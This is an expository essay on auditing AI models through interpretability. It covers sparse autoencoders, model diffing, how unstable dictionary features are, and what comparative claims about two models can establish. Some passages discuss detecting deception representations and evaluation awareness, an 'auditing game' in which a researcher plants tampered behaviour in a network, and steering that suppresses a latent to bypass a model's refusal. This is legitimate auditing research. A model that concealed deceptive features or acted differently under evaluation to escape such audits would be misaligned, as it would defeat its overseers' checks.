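# Auditing what changed in an AI model versus what the model contains

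## Features, fine-tuning and the idea of comparing models

Auditors of an AI model try to establish, usually before release, what the model can do and whether it is likely to behave badly. Most give the model test questions and score its answers. According to Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), the weakness of this approach is that people write tests only for risks they have already thought of. Some auditors therefore also examine the numbers inside the model. They may study what those numbers represent, or compare the model with a second one, often an earlier version of the same model. Researchers call this comparison "model diffing", after the tool programmers use to list the changes between two versions of a file.

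### Activations and features

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes how such a model processes a prompt. The software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each of the network's several dozen layers computes a vector of numbers for every token. These vectors are called activations. The activation at one position can draw on earlier positions but not on later ones, and the answer comes from the activation at the last position after the final layer. An auditor with access to the model can record, replace and restore any activation, but each one consists of thousands of unlabeled numbers.

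It would be convenient if each number, or "neuron", stood for one concept. Many neurons instead respond in several unrelated contexts, so most researchers now look for concepts in directions, meaning particular combinations of neurons. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write the idea as

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i$$

Here $f(x)$ is the vector for a text $x$, $a_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, and $z_i(x)$ is how strongly that concept is present in the text. In their example, the vector for a headline about Novak Djokovic beating Rafael Nadal at Wimbledon would be a weighted sum of directions for tennis, each player, England, a decisive victory and so on.

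The number of concepts $M$ can be far larger than the number of dimensions $d$. Only $d$ directions can be perpendicular to one another, so a network with more concepts than dimensions has to use directions that overlap slightly, an idea called the superposition hypothesis. The concepts can still be told apart because any one text involves few of them. Suppose that no text needs more than $K$ concepts and that no combination of up to $2K$ directions comes close to cancelling out. If two different descriptions, each using at most $K$ concepts, produced the same vector, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most $2K$ directions that summed to zero, which contradicts the assumption. The vector therefore determines the concepts, provided the right directions are already known.

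*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that researchers mean by "feature": single neurons, directions, the entries of a learned dictionary, and the parts of a circuit. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, add that people use the word both for something inside the model and for the thing in the world that it represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The useful sense for an auditor is the internal one, in which a feature is a direction or unit in the activations that someone takes to represent a concept.

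### Learning a dictionary

Nobody hands the auditor the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns candidates for them from a large stock of activations. In the standard form, which *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) sets out, an encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $f_1(x),\dots,f_m(x)$, and a decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from that list. Leaving out a constant offset, the rebuilding error is

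$$L_{\text{rec}}=\Big\|x-\sum_{j=1}^{m} f_j(x)\,d_j\Big\|_2^2$$

where $d_j$ is the direction that belongs to entry $j$. On its own this term would allow the autoencoder to use thousands of entries at once. A second term charges for their use:

$$L_{\text{sparse}}=\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{m}|f_j(x)|$$

Training minimises the sum of the two terms, and the experimenter picks $\lambda$, which sets the penalty for an active entry relative to a rebuilding error. Neither term involves concepts or meaning. Each entry is called a latent, and the whole list is called a dictionary. Researchers assign meanings to the latents after training, typically by reading the texts on which each latent is most active, and a latent may or may not match a real feature.

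The dictionaries can be very large. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), discusses one with 34 million latents for activations of roughly 10,000 dimensions. About 100 of the latents are active at a time. The dictionary seems to have a separate latent for just over half of London's 32 boroughs.

A latent can track a concept without influencing the model's behaviour. Researchers usually test for influence by steering, which means suppressing or amplifying the latent's direction while the model runs and watching how the output changes. In Anthropic's demonstration, researchers suppressed a latent they had labelled "Chinese Communist Party alignment" in the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and the model began to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it ordinarily refuses to do. Amplifying an "American exceptionalism"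 latent in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced assertions of American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect. This second result is evidence that the direction can drive the behaviour, but rather weak evidence that the model relies on it in normal use.

### What fine-tuning changes

Developers build a language model in two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and most of its features form during this phase. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) reports that most features begin to form around a specific point in training and that more complex ones form later. Pretraining produces a base model, which fine-tuning (or post-training) then turns into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example dialogues, and further stages, many of them forms of reinforcement learning,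 reward it for better answers.

Researchers have generally expected fine-tuning to change a model much less than pretraining does. Laubrock traces this view to the "superficial alignment hypothesis" of Zhou and colleagues (2023), which holds that a model gets its knowledge in pretraining and afterwards mainly learns a format and style of response. One finding that supports the hypothesis is that a good prompt, or a few well-chosen examples, can elicit much of an assistant's behaviour from a base model.

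Measurements of the weights partly support this expectation. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that between 68.5% and 96% of the parameters had stayed the same, to within a small numerical tolerance. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. However, a change in parameters does not necessarily mean a change in the model's concepts. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned two base models in both ways on identical data and compared their features using a crosscoder (a sparse autoencoder trained on several models at once). Under either method, the base and fine-tuned models shared most features, although supervised fine-tuning quickly added many specialised ones and reinforcement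 learning made more limited changes.

Two things should temper this expectation. First, developers now use far more reinforcement learning to train their leading models than they did when the method took hold, a shift that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes as massive. More training does not necessarily change most of a model's parameters, however. Mukherjee and colleagues included one model that had undergone a long run of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and 86% of its parameters had not changed. Second, a small internal change can produce a large change in behaviour. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled examples of human and AI-written news to an otherwise identical set of fine-tuning data. The model became better at telling the two apart in newspaper and textbook material, but its judgments on chat messages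 were reversed. Simple classifiers applied to the model's activations for the texts themselves showed little change. The training had mostly altered how the model used its representation of a text to produce an answer.

### Realism and instrumentalism about features

Realism about features is the view that features exist in the network regardless of the method used to find them. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call features "unseen entities that we must posit and discover like subatomic particles". They do not insist that features are directions, and a realist can think that today's dictionaries find them badly. Peng and colleagues make the most developed recent case for realism. They prove that if activations are sparse sums of directions, and if texts combine the concepts richly enough, then no rival dictionary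 can do the same job with fewer entries unless it sometimes uses at least twice as many entries at once. Their theory predicts that small dictionaries should find the most common features and that larger ones should keep them. They tested two embedding models, which turn text into vectors but do not generate it. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of about 4,000 latents reappeared in every larger size up to 131,072. Dictionaries from different bodies of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. This is more stability than many researchers expected, though it leaves a good part of each dictionary unaccounted for.

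Instrumentalism about features is the view that features are useful descriptions, to be judged by what they let us predict and control. On this view, it is not a problem if two methods return different lists. Williams and colleagues come close to this view when they criticize the assumption of a "One True Decomposition". They would have researchers judge a decomposition of a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, much as biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one. They call their position explanatory pluralism, which leaves room for several levels to be real at once. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) give practical advice in the same spirit in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They found that small dictionaries miss things and that latents often break down into further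 latents, so they suggest choosing whatever dictionary size suits the task.

In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, a researcher at Google DeepMind, illustrates the disagreement with an imagined model that represents coloured shapes by combining one of three colours with one of three shapes. A dictionary could describe it with six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape. A bigger dictionary could use nine, one for each combination, such as red circle. Both would rebuild the activations. A realist thinks that one of these descriptions of the network is wrong, whereas an instrumentalist wants to know what the description is for.

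### Claims about one model and claims about two

The dispute matters to auditors because their reports make claims about features. "This model contains a feature for being under evaluation" is an absolute claim, because it concerns one model alone. "This model represents being under evaluation more strongly than its base model does" is a comparative claim, with the base model as the reference model. Heidari and colleagues (2026), whose work Laubrock summarises, followed this representation through the published checkpoints of one model and found that it was already present in the base model and that supervised fine-tuning amplified it. Both claims would therefore be true of the fine-tuned model, but an auditor who reported that fine-tuning had created the feature would be mistaken. Comparative claims may also need weaker assumptions about whether features are real, which is a large part of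 their interest.

### Where model diffing came from

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trace the problem of model diffing to OpenAI's Clarity team, an interpretability group that described it in a 2018 write-up of its research agenda. Chris Olah, who led the team, presented model diffing as a safety strategy at a workshop in Iceland in 2019. That November, Evan Hubinger gave an early public description in his post *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, written after long exchanges with Olah. Hubinger describes model diffing as systematically comparing models in terms of "high-level concepts and abstractions", and suggests that an overseer could use it to follow how a model changes during training. He also describes an "auditing game" in which one researcher tampers with a network, for instance so that it labels pictures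 containing both dogs and cats as rifles, and another has to work out what was done from the altered network alone. If the second researcher also had the original network, the game would be an exercise in model diffing, and presumably easier.

Many researchers now use the term more narrowly, for comparisons before and after fine-tuning, as Minder and colleagues do in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues also apply it to methods that don't examine the model's internals, in which a language model writes a plain description of how behaviour differs.

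Research on comparing models has drawn on an analogy with software throughout. Programmers who approve an update read only the lines that changed. Lindsey and colleagues hope that reviewers might check a model's safety in the same way, by looking at how it differs from a model already in use. Anthropic gives the example of a program with a million lines of code, of which 50 are new. Reviewing only the differences would save labour, and reviewers would not need to know in advance what to look for, because the comparison would show them where to look. For fine-tuned models, *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* states that what changed in fine-tuning "seems likely to capture most safety-relevant circuitry". These benefits depend on the list of changes being short and readable. Anthropic concedes that a single comparison of two models can turn up thousands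 of features, only a small fraction of which may matter.

The analogy breaks down because a network's parameters, unlike a program's lines, are not units that two reviewers can read and agree on. Subtracting one model's parameters from another's gives an exact difference, but it consists of billions of numbers that nobody can read. The amount of numerical change also doesn't show how much there is to explain, since a change that can be described in one line, such as a rotation, can alter almost every entry of a matrix. He and Cao (2025), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, found that much of what fine-tuning does to weight matrices amounts to a nearly uniform rescaling together with consistent rotations.

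According to Hubinger, Olah pictured interpretability as a kind of reverse compilation that would turn a network into code people could read, even if the code were as long as the Linux kernel. With such code, an auditor could compare two versions line by line. Without it, the auditor has to infer the units of change, and the choice of units affects the result. For example, if fine-tuning teaches Smith's imaginary model a fourth colour, an auditor would count one new feature using the dictionary of separate colours and shapes, but three using the dictionary of combinations, one for each shape in the new colour.

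## What it takes to say that a model contains or lacks a concept

Suppose an auditor reports that a model contains a representation of deception. The evidence is usually a latent that becomes active on texts about lying. To infer the claim from this evidence, the auditor has to assume that the model's activations are made up of particular units, regardless of the dictionary used to describe them. The auditor also has to assume that this latent matches one of those units, rather than a fragment of one or a blend of several, and that "deception" is the right name for it.

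Anyone who reports that the model lacks a representation of deception also assumes that the search was complete, because the claim covers every unit in the model. A complete search requires that the dictionary missed nothing relevant and that no latent labeled as something else actually represents deception. The claim that nothing relevant differs between two models is universal in the same way.

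### Whether the name fits

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of notes on Anthropic's 2024 study of its model Claude 3 Sonnet, warns that naming latents after their most active texts gives "a false sense of security". The best-known latent from that study is named after the Golden Gate Bridge, but most of the text that activates it has nothing to do with the bridge. An auditor who treated every activation of a "deception" latent, however weak, as a sign of deception could make the same mistake.

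Following Jacqueline Harding, Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a pattern of activations represents a property only if it passes three tests. First, the pattern must carry information about the property. If the property is deception, for example, a simple classifier should be able to tell from the activations whether a text is deceptive. Second, the model must use that information, so that removing it makes the model worse at tasks that depend on it. Third, the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. If someone copies the pattern from a deceptive text into the processing of an honest one, the model should become more likely to treat the honest text as deceptive. Texts that strongly activate a latent are evidence only for the first test, so they aren't enough to show that the latent represents a property.

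A latent could pass all three tests and still be mislabeled. Williams and colleagues point to the long-standing philosophical problem of explaining what makes a representation stand for cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. For deception, the possible meanings are more similar. A latent might respond to lying as a topic, to fictional villains, to one person accusing another of dishonesty, or to the model's own attempt to mislead. The auditor cares most about the last of these, and can identify it only with test cases in which each of the four occurs without the others.

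### Dictionaries trained from different random seeds

Better experiments can correct a latent's inaccurate name. Latents that appear or disappear depending on the details of a training run are harder to deal with.

A sparse autoencoder starts training from random numbers set by a "seed". If its latents were the model's own units, the choice of seed should hardly matter. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia 160M, a small research model. They trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents on one layer's activations, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the seed. An algorithm then paired the latents of the two dictionaries one to one, maximizing the overall cosine similarity between paired directions. Cosine similarity is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

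Each latent has one direction for detecting its pattern and another for rebuilding it. Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared if both directions matched the same latent in the other dictionary, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents met this standard. In a dictionary of about 131,000 latents for the larger Llama 3 8B, 30% did. When they trained nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35% of latents appeared in just one.

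Some of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 at predicting when it would be active. The latent paired with it in the other dictionary responded to short runs of characters inside longer words. An auditor with only the second dictionary could easily have concluded that the model had no feature for such citations. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a complete list of the features the model truly uses.

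The size of the problem depends on how one trains the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between smaller dictionaries and between those trained for longer. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2. They matched latents by rebuilding direction alone and found that the average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Latents varied widely around that average. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

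Gerasimov and colleagues deleted latents from the rebuilt activations and measured how much worse the reconstruction and the model's predictions became. Deleting stable latents did far more damage than deleting unstable ones, even though the researchers deleted four unstable latents for every stable one to compensate for the unstable latents being active less often.

The unstable latents from different runs lay in nearly the same region of the activation space, so they were not just noise. Each run seems to have divided that region differently. To test whether this could happen when the true features are known, the researchers generated artificial 32-dimensional activations from 100 features they had defined. They gave 80 of these features generic directions and confined the other 20 to a single plane. Dictionaries recovered the 80 almost every time, but latents for the 20 reappeared only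 about a quarter of the time.

In this experiment, there was a fact about the features because the experimenters had put them there, and the dictionaries still disagreed, so such disagreement is compatible with realism. It does undermine the inference from a latent in one dictionary to a corresponding feature in the model, at least when nobody has looked for that latent in a second run.

Dictionaries trained with the sparsity penalty described in the previous section had almost no unstable latents, but they captured 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the newer kind that keeps a fixed number of latents active. More training reduced instability only up to a point, and about 8% of the latents in the main set-up were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

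The finding that unstable latents matter little gives an auditor only limited reassurance, because the measurements average over ordinary text. A feature that a model used only when it had a chance to mislead someone would barely affect such an average, however important it was on those occasions. Many of the unstable latents in GPT-2 tracked surface details such as punctuation and fragments of words, but they were also rarer than stable ones, active on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%.

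Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that a dictionary's overall quality does not show whether its latents can be trusted. They trained dictionaries on between 5 million and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. Even the small runs reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the reference. Yet for one common design, applied to Google's Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the latents from the smallest run closely matched a reference latent, rising to 29% at 50 million tokens. Looser matches were weak evidence that two latents represented the same concept. One such match paired a latent for medical topics with a latent for mathematical expressions and code.

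Ghosh and colleagues also prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data converge on the same latents as those amounts grow. The proof assumes that training comes close to the best possible solution, and that all the best solutions contain the same latents, though possibly in a different order. The second assumption, called identifiability, is more or less what a realist would want to establish. Peng and colleagues' theorem, described in the previous section, is one attempt to specify when something like it holds.

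### Dictionaries of different sizes

Even with a fixed seed, researchers must still choose the size of the dictionary. Leask and colleagues call a set of units "canonical" if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units do not break down into smaller ones). They examined eight dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 latents, for one layer of GPT-2 Small, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

Completeness was tested by adding latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, one at a time. If the smaller dictionary already covers what a latent represents, adding it counts the same information twice and makes the reconstruction worse. If the reconstruction improves, the smaller dictionary was missing something. Many of the added latents improved the reconstruction. For example, the 1,536-latent dictionary had a latent for the phrase "make sure", which had no close counterpart in the 768-latent dictionary. Where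 the phrase occurred, the smaller dictionary's error rose by 0.59, about twice the rise for the larger one. In all, 657 of the 1,536 latents had no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary.

Enlarging the dictionary, the obvious remedy, also produces more latents that look like compounds. Leask and colleagues trained a second, much smaller dictionary to rebuild the 49,152 latent directions in one of their large dictionaries, using about four parts for each direction. The second dictionary split the latent for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

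These decompositions accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, which leaves room for something specific to Einstein. Being able to write a direction as a sum of others also does not show that the model builds it that way. Still, the result is a problem for auditors who want to list a model's concepts, because the list could change with the dictionary even if the model stays the same. One dictionary might have a single latent for deception, while a bigger one might have latents for fraud, white lies and bluffing at cards, and perhaps none for deception in general.

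### What a failed search shows

The example of London's boroughs in the previous section shows that a dictionary can be incomplete. Anthropic's researchers trained a dictionary on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 and found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, although the model could list them all when asked and could name tens of streets in many of them. Anyone who relied on the dictionary to find out which boroughs the model knew would have missed about a dozen.

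A little arithmetic shows how much a search of this quality can tell an auditor. Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that the concept is in the model, and let $s$ be the proportion of concepts present that the search finds. Suppose too that the search never reports a concept that is absent. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the concept is there after the search has found nothing is

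$$P(\text{present}\mid\text{nothing found})=\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)}$$

If a model is equally likely to contain or lack a concept, and a search finds 60% of the concepts the model contains, the probability that the model contains a concept the search failed to find is $0.2/0.7$, or about 29%. Out of 100 concepts, the model contains 50, of which the search finds 30 and misses 20. The search also finds nothing for the 50 the model lacks, so 20 of the 70 failed searches are for concepts the model contains.

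The search would have to find about 95% of concepts for the remaining probability to fall to 5%. Even odds may also be too low a starting point. A vast amount of human writing includes a great deal about lying, so an auditor might begin 90% confident that a model trained on it had some representation of deception. That auditor should still be 78% confident after the failed search. A second dictionary, trained from a new seed, would lower the original 29% to 14% if the two searches missed concepts independently. They probably don't, since a concept that is rare in the training text is likely to be missing from both dictionaries.

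The most serious difficulty is that nobody knows $s$ for a concept like deception. The researchers could work it out for boroughs because the model's answers readily showed what it had learned. An auditor looking for something a model might conceal has no such answers to work from, and the value of $s$ for boroughs may be a poor guide.

The assumption of no false positives is also generous. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of the fish's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. Methods for interpreting neural networks can fail in a similar way, by producing plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Gerasimov and colleagues found this when they trained dictionaries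 on an untrained GPT-2. Automatically written descriptions of the latents could still score well, although few latents reappeared under another seed.

If the search in the example also reported 20% of absent concepts as present, finding a "deception" latent would mean only a 75% chance that the model had the concept, and finding no such latent would still leave a 33% chance. Retraining with several seeds can eliminate some of these false positives and takes fairly little compute.

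### The argument from explanatory success

Despite results like these, Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a reason to think that a network has features of its own. They use the "no miracles" argument, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam made famous as a defence of scientific realism. According to this argument, scientific theories accurately predict things nobody has yet observed, which would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth. It is more reasonable to think that the theories are roughly true and that the unseen things they mention, such as electrons, exist.

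Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the argument twice. They first treat the network as the theory. It predicts unseen data well, which would be miraculous unless its internal representations corresponded, at least roughly, to things in the world. They then treat a researcher's explanation of the network as the theory. If that explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and the activations pass Harding's tests, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for the explanation to be wrong about how the network works. They conclude that "we ought to be realists about features, as variables of computation", and that each network has a single ideal explanation in terms of its own structure.

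The first application gives a decent reason to believe that the network contains something to discover, but it does not tell an auditor what form that takes. The second could in principle support a claim about a particular feature, but it sets a demanding standard. Their example of an explanation that meets it is one of how a network does modular arithmetic, and they acknowledge that other explanations fit less well from layer to layer. A latent that activates on stories about liars falls far short of this standard.

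*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attacks the step from success to a single explanation. On its account, anyone explaining a network has to settle which questions $q$ the explanation should answer, which explanations $e$ are admissible, and how to measure the error $D$ between the network's true answer and the one the explanation gives. The quality of an explanation is then its average error:

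$$L(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D\big(q(M),\,S_e(q)\big)\big]$$

Here $q(M)$ is the true answer for model $M$ and $S_e(q)$ is the answer according to explanation $e$. The task is identifiable if exactly one admissible explanation has the lowest average error, setting aside differences that everyone agrees to ignore. If several incompatible explanations tie, the no-miracles argument supports each equally, so their success is no reason to believe one over the others.

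Sometimes incompatible explanations of a model fit the evidence equally well. Exhaustive studies of toy networks have found many incompatible circuits for the same behaviour, even among circuits that were both accurate and as small as possible. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes this to two causes. Sometimes the observations don't contain enough information to separate the candidates, which is the usual problem with sparse autoencoders, and the remedy is to allow fewer kinds of explanation. In other cases the network contains several pathways, each sufficient to produce the behaviour, and more targeted interventions may tell them apart. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have proposed choosing between rival explanations by their simplicity and other virtues. This will often help, but not when the two simplest explanations are mirror images of each other, as in one of the paper's examples.

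None of this refutes realism, and the paper does not claim that it does. It calls identifiability "the empirical precondition for realist claims", which a realist can accept and test. The results so far support a partial realism. About half of the latents in the GPT-2 experiment reappeared under nearly every change of seed, and Peng and colleagues found that most features from small dictionaries persisted in larger ones, though only in embedding models. A realist can reasonably believe in features like these. An auditor therefore needs evidence about the particular latent in the report, because other latents in the same dictionary may be much more or less stable.

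### What an instrumentalist can still assert

An instrumentalist doesn't assume that the model has units of its own, and loses less by this than one might expect. On this view, it isn't a failure when latents split in larger dictionaries, and an auditor can simply report what the chosen dictionary lets them do.

Suppose a report reads: "In this dictionary, one latent separates deceptive from honest answers with 90% accuracy on examples we had not used before. Suppressing it halves the rate of deceptive answers. We found a close match in 18 of 20 retrained dictionaries." Each claim can be tested without settling whether the latent is one of the model's true parts. The investigator chooses the questions, the admissible explanations and the measure of error, but according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which explanation then does best is an objective matter. The paper also recommends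 repeating the analysis on scrambled versions of the network. If the original result beats twenty such controls, its p-value is $1/21$, which is below the conventional 5% threshold for significance.

Instrumentalists also find it harder to show that a concept is absent than that it is present. Saying that a model has no representation of deception means that no useful description of the model would include one, and no auditor has tried every description. An auditor can instead report that no latent in a given dictionary predicted deception better than some stated level, and that the same search found a stated share of comparable concepts already known to be present. To measure that share, the auditor has to test the search on concepts whose presence can be established by other means, as Anthropic's researchers did with the boroughs.

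## Why a claim about a difference can assume less

An auditor who can't tell whether a model represents deception may still be able to show that it deceives people more often than its predecessor did, or that its activations have shifted in a particular way. The table lists six such claims in order of how much they assume, from least to most. A is the reference model and B is the model under audit.

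| Claim | Example | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs differ | B deceives more often than A on these prompts | The same prompts and scoring suit both models |
| Activations differ along a direction | On the same texts, B's activations lie further along direction $v$ | The two models' neurons correspond |
| The direction causes the difference in behaviour | Giving B the values that A has along $v$ removes most of the extra deception | The change affects behaviour only by way of $v$ |
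| A latent weighs more in one model | The "deception" latent has a larger decoder norm in B | The latent stands for the same thing in both models |
| Novelty | B has a feature for deception and A does not | The feature is real, and the search of A was complete |
| No change | A and B do not differ in any relevant feature | The search covered everything relevant in both models |

The claims are ordered by what they assume about features, not by how hard they are to establish. An auditor can read decoder norms off a trained crosscoder in seconds, but a difference in those norms is informative only if the latent has the same meaning in both models. Showing that a direction causes a behaviour requires an experiment, which can use any direction.

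Claims about outputs need no assumptions about features, because nobody looks inside the models. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, put the same 100 questions on topics sensitive in China to eight models, including DeepSeek-R1. A separate network turned each answer into a vector, and each model's score was the average distance of its answers from those of the other models:

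$$D(M_j)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq j}\text{dist}\big(e_i^{(j)},e_i^{(k)}\big)$$

Here $e_i^{(j)}$ is the vector for model $j$'s answer to question $i$, $N$ is the number of questions and $K$ is the number of models. Arbabi and Kerschbaum warn that the score means little on its own. They don't assume the other models are unbiased, so a high score shows only that one model departs from the rest.

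Comparisons of outputs can be more sensitive than this. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that two models assign to every possible next token. This comparison can show what fine-tuning changed, even on unrelated text and even when the change isn't apparent from what the models write. Kempf and colleagues found that having a language model describe behavioural differences worked about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, and usually picked out more abstract differences. So for differences in behaviour, an auditor may lose little by making the weaker claim.

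To compare activations along a direction $v$, the auditor computes $v\cdot x_B-v\cdot x_A$ for the same token in both models. This assumes that $v$ picks out the same combination of neurons in each model, but not that it stands for a concept. The assumption is reasonable for a base model and its fine-tuned version, because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights. The neurons of two separately trained models don't correspond in this way.

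Using latents to compare two models requires assumptions about features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats a large difference in a feature's activation between two models as a sign that the feature has changed. This is correct only if both models share the same feature.

Nobody seems to have explained in one place why some comparative claims can rely on weaker assumptions than absolute ones. Three arguments from other fields support the idea, although none of them was about neural networks.

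### Scales without a true zero

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether anyone could measure human sensation. Its members debated the matter for seven years without agreeing. The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, proposed to settle the dispute by recognising several kinds of scale, which differ in how freely one can change the numbers without losing anything. On what he called an interval scale, one can replace every value $x$ by

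$$x'=ax+b$$

with $a$ positive. Because one can add any constant $b$, the position of zero is a convention.

Temperature is the standard example. If it is 10°C in the morning and 20°C at noon, the noon figure is twice the morning one, but only in Celsius. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 50 and 68. Noon is warmer on both scales, and a further rise to 30°C (86°F) is as large as the first rise on both. Dates work the same way. The year 2000 isn't twice the year 1000 in any useful sense, but one period can be twice as long as another, because periods have a true zero even though calendars don't.

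Many of an auditor's measurements depend on where zero is set. An activation's position along a direction, for example, is measured from a starting point, and the constant offset in a sparse autoencoder is only one possible choice. A reading of 3 or 0 along a direction associated with deception therefore doesn't show whether a model represents deception. But if model B's reading is 3 higher than model A's, that difference stays the same when the shared starting point moves, because both readings change equally.

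Both readings have to be on the same scale. A room at 60°F is colder than one at 20°C, although 60 is the larger number. Some scales give only an order, so the size of a gap has no fixed meaning. Arbabi and Kerschbaum had this problem with a second method, which used a language model to grade answers on a scale from factual to censored. Since the step from 2 to 3 may not equal the step from 3 to 4, they used medians instead of averages. They still subtracted the other models' median grade from the target's, but strictly speaking only the sign of that gap is meaningful.

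Stevens remarked that psychologists rarely need to say what zero intelligence would be, because the people they test all have a good deal of it. An auditor who wants to report that a model lacks a concept does need a true zero, which an interval scale doesn't have.

### Errors that cancel

Suppose that a method measures how strongly each model represents deception, and that the true values are 2 for A and 5 for B. The method also adds an unknown error $e$ to both readings. Then

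$$(5+e)-(2+e)=3$$

If $e$ is 4, the readings are 6 and 9, and both are badly wrong. If $e$ is −2, they are 0 and 3, and A seems not to represent deception at all. The difference is 3 either way, which is correct, so the auditor doesn't need to know $e$. But this works only if the method makes the same error on both models, and some methods for comparing models don't.

Economists and epidemiologists use a more elaborate version called difference-in-differences. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) describes it as the most widely used design for drawing causal conclusions from observational data. Researchers compare the change over time in a treated group with the change in an untreated group, so any constant difference between the groups cancels out. Renson and Westreich (2025), in *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?*, give the example of John Snow's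 nineteenth-century study of cholera and water supply. The death rates in Snow's two groups were 14 and 8 per 1,000 before the treatment began, so comparing only the later rates would have been misleading.

An auditor can apply this design to two models and two kinds of text. Suppose that the method now adds 4 to every reading from A and 7 to every reading from B, and that honest texts have a true value of zero. A's readings are 4 on honest texts and 6 on deceptive ones, while B's are 7 and 12. The difference in differences is

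$$(12-7)-(6-4)=3$$

The answer is correct even though the errors differ between the models, because each model's error only has to be the same for honest and deceptive texts.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a method with a similar layout for working out which features come from fine-tuning. Researchers train a dictionary on the base model with the original data, then continue training it on the other three combinations: the base model with the fine-tuning data, the fine-tuned model with the original data, and the fine-tuned model with the fine-tuning data. This helps them separate the effect of new text from the effect of new weights.

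Renson and Westreich show what difference-in-differences assumes. After the treatment, the gap between the groups is the treatment's effect plus $c_1$, the gap that would have existed without the treatment. Researchers can't observe $c_1$, so they subtract $c_0$, the gap from before the treatment. The result is right only if $c_1=c_0$.

Whether the bias stays constant also depends on how one measures it. Suppose, adapting the figures in Renson and Westreich's paper, that the risk of a disease rises from 5% to 10% in the untreated group and from 35% to 50% in the treated group. If the risk without treatment would have risen by the same number of percentage points in both groups, the treated group would have reached 40%, so the treatment raised its risk by 10 points. If the risk would have risen in the same proportion, the treated group would have reached 70%, so the treatment lowered its risk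 by 20 points.

An auditor likewise has to choose whether to subtract two readings or divide them. Suppose the true values are 2 and 5, and the method multiplies both by an unknown factor $k$, so the readings are $2k$ and $5k$. Dividing the second by the first gives 2.5 whatever $k$ is, but subtracting the first from the second gives $3k$, which depends on $k$ just as the readings do.

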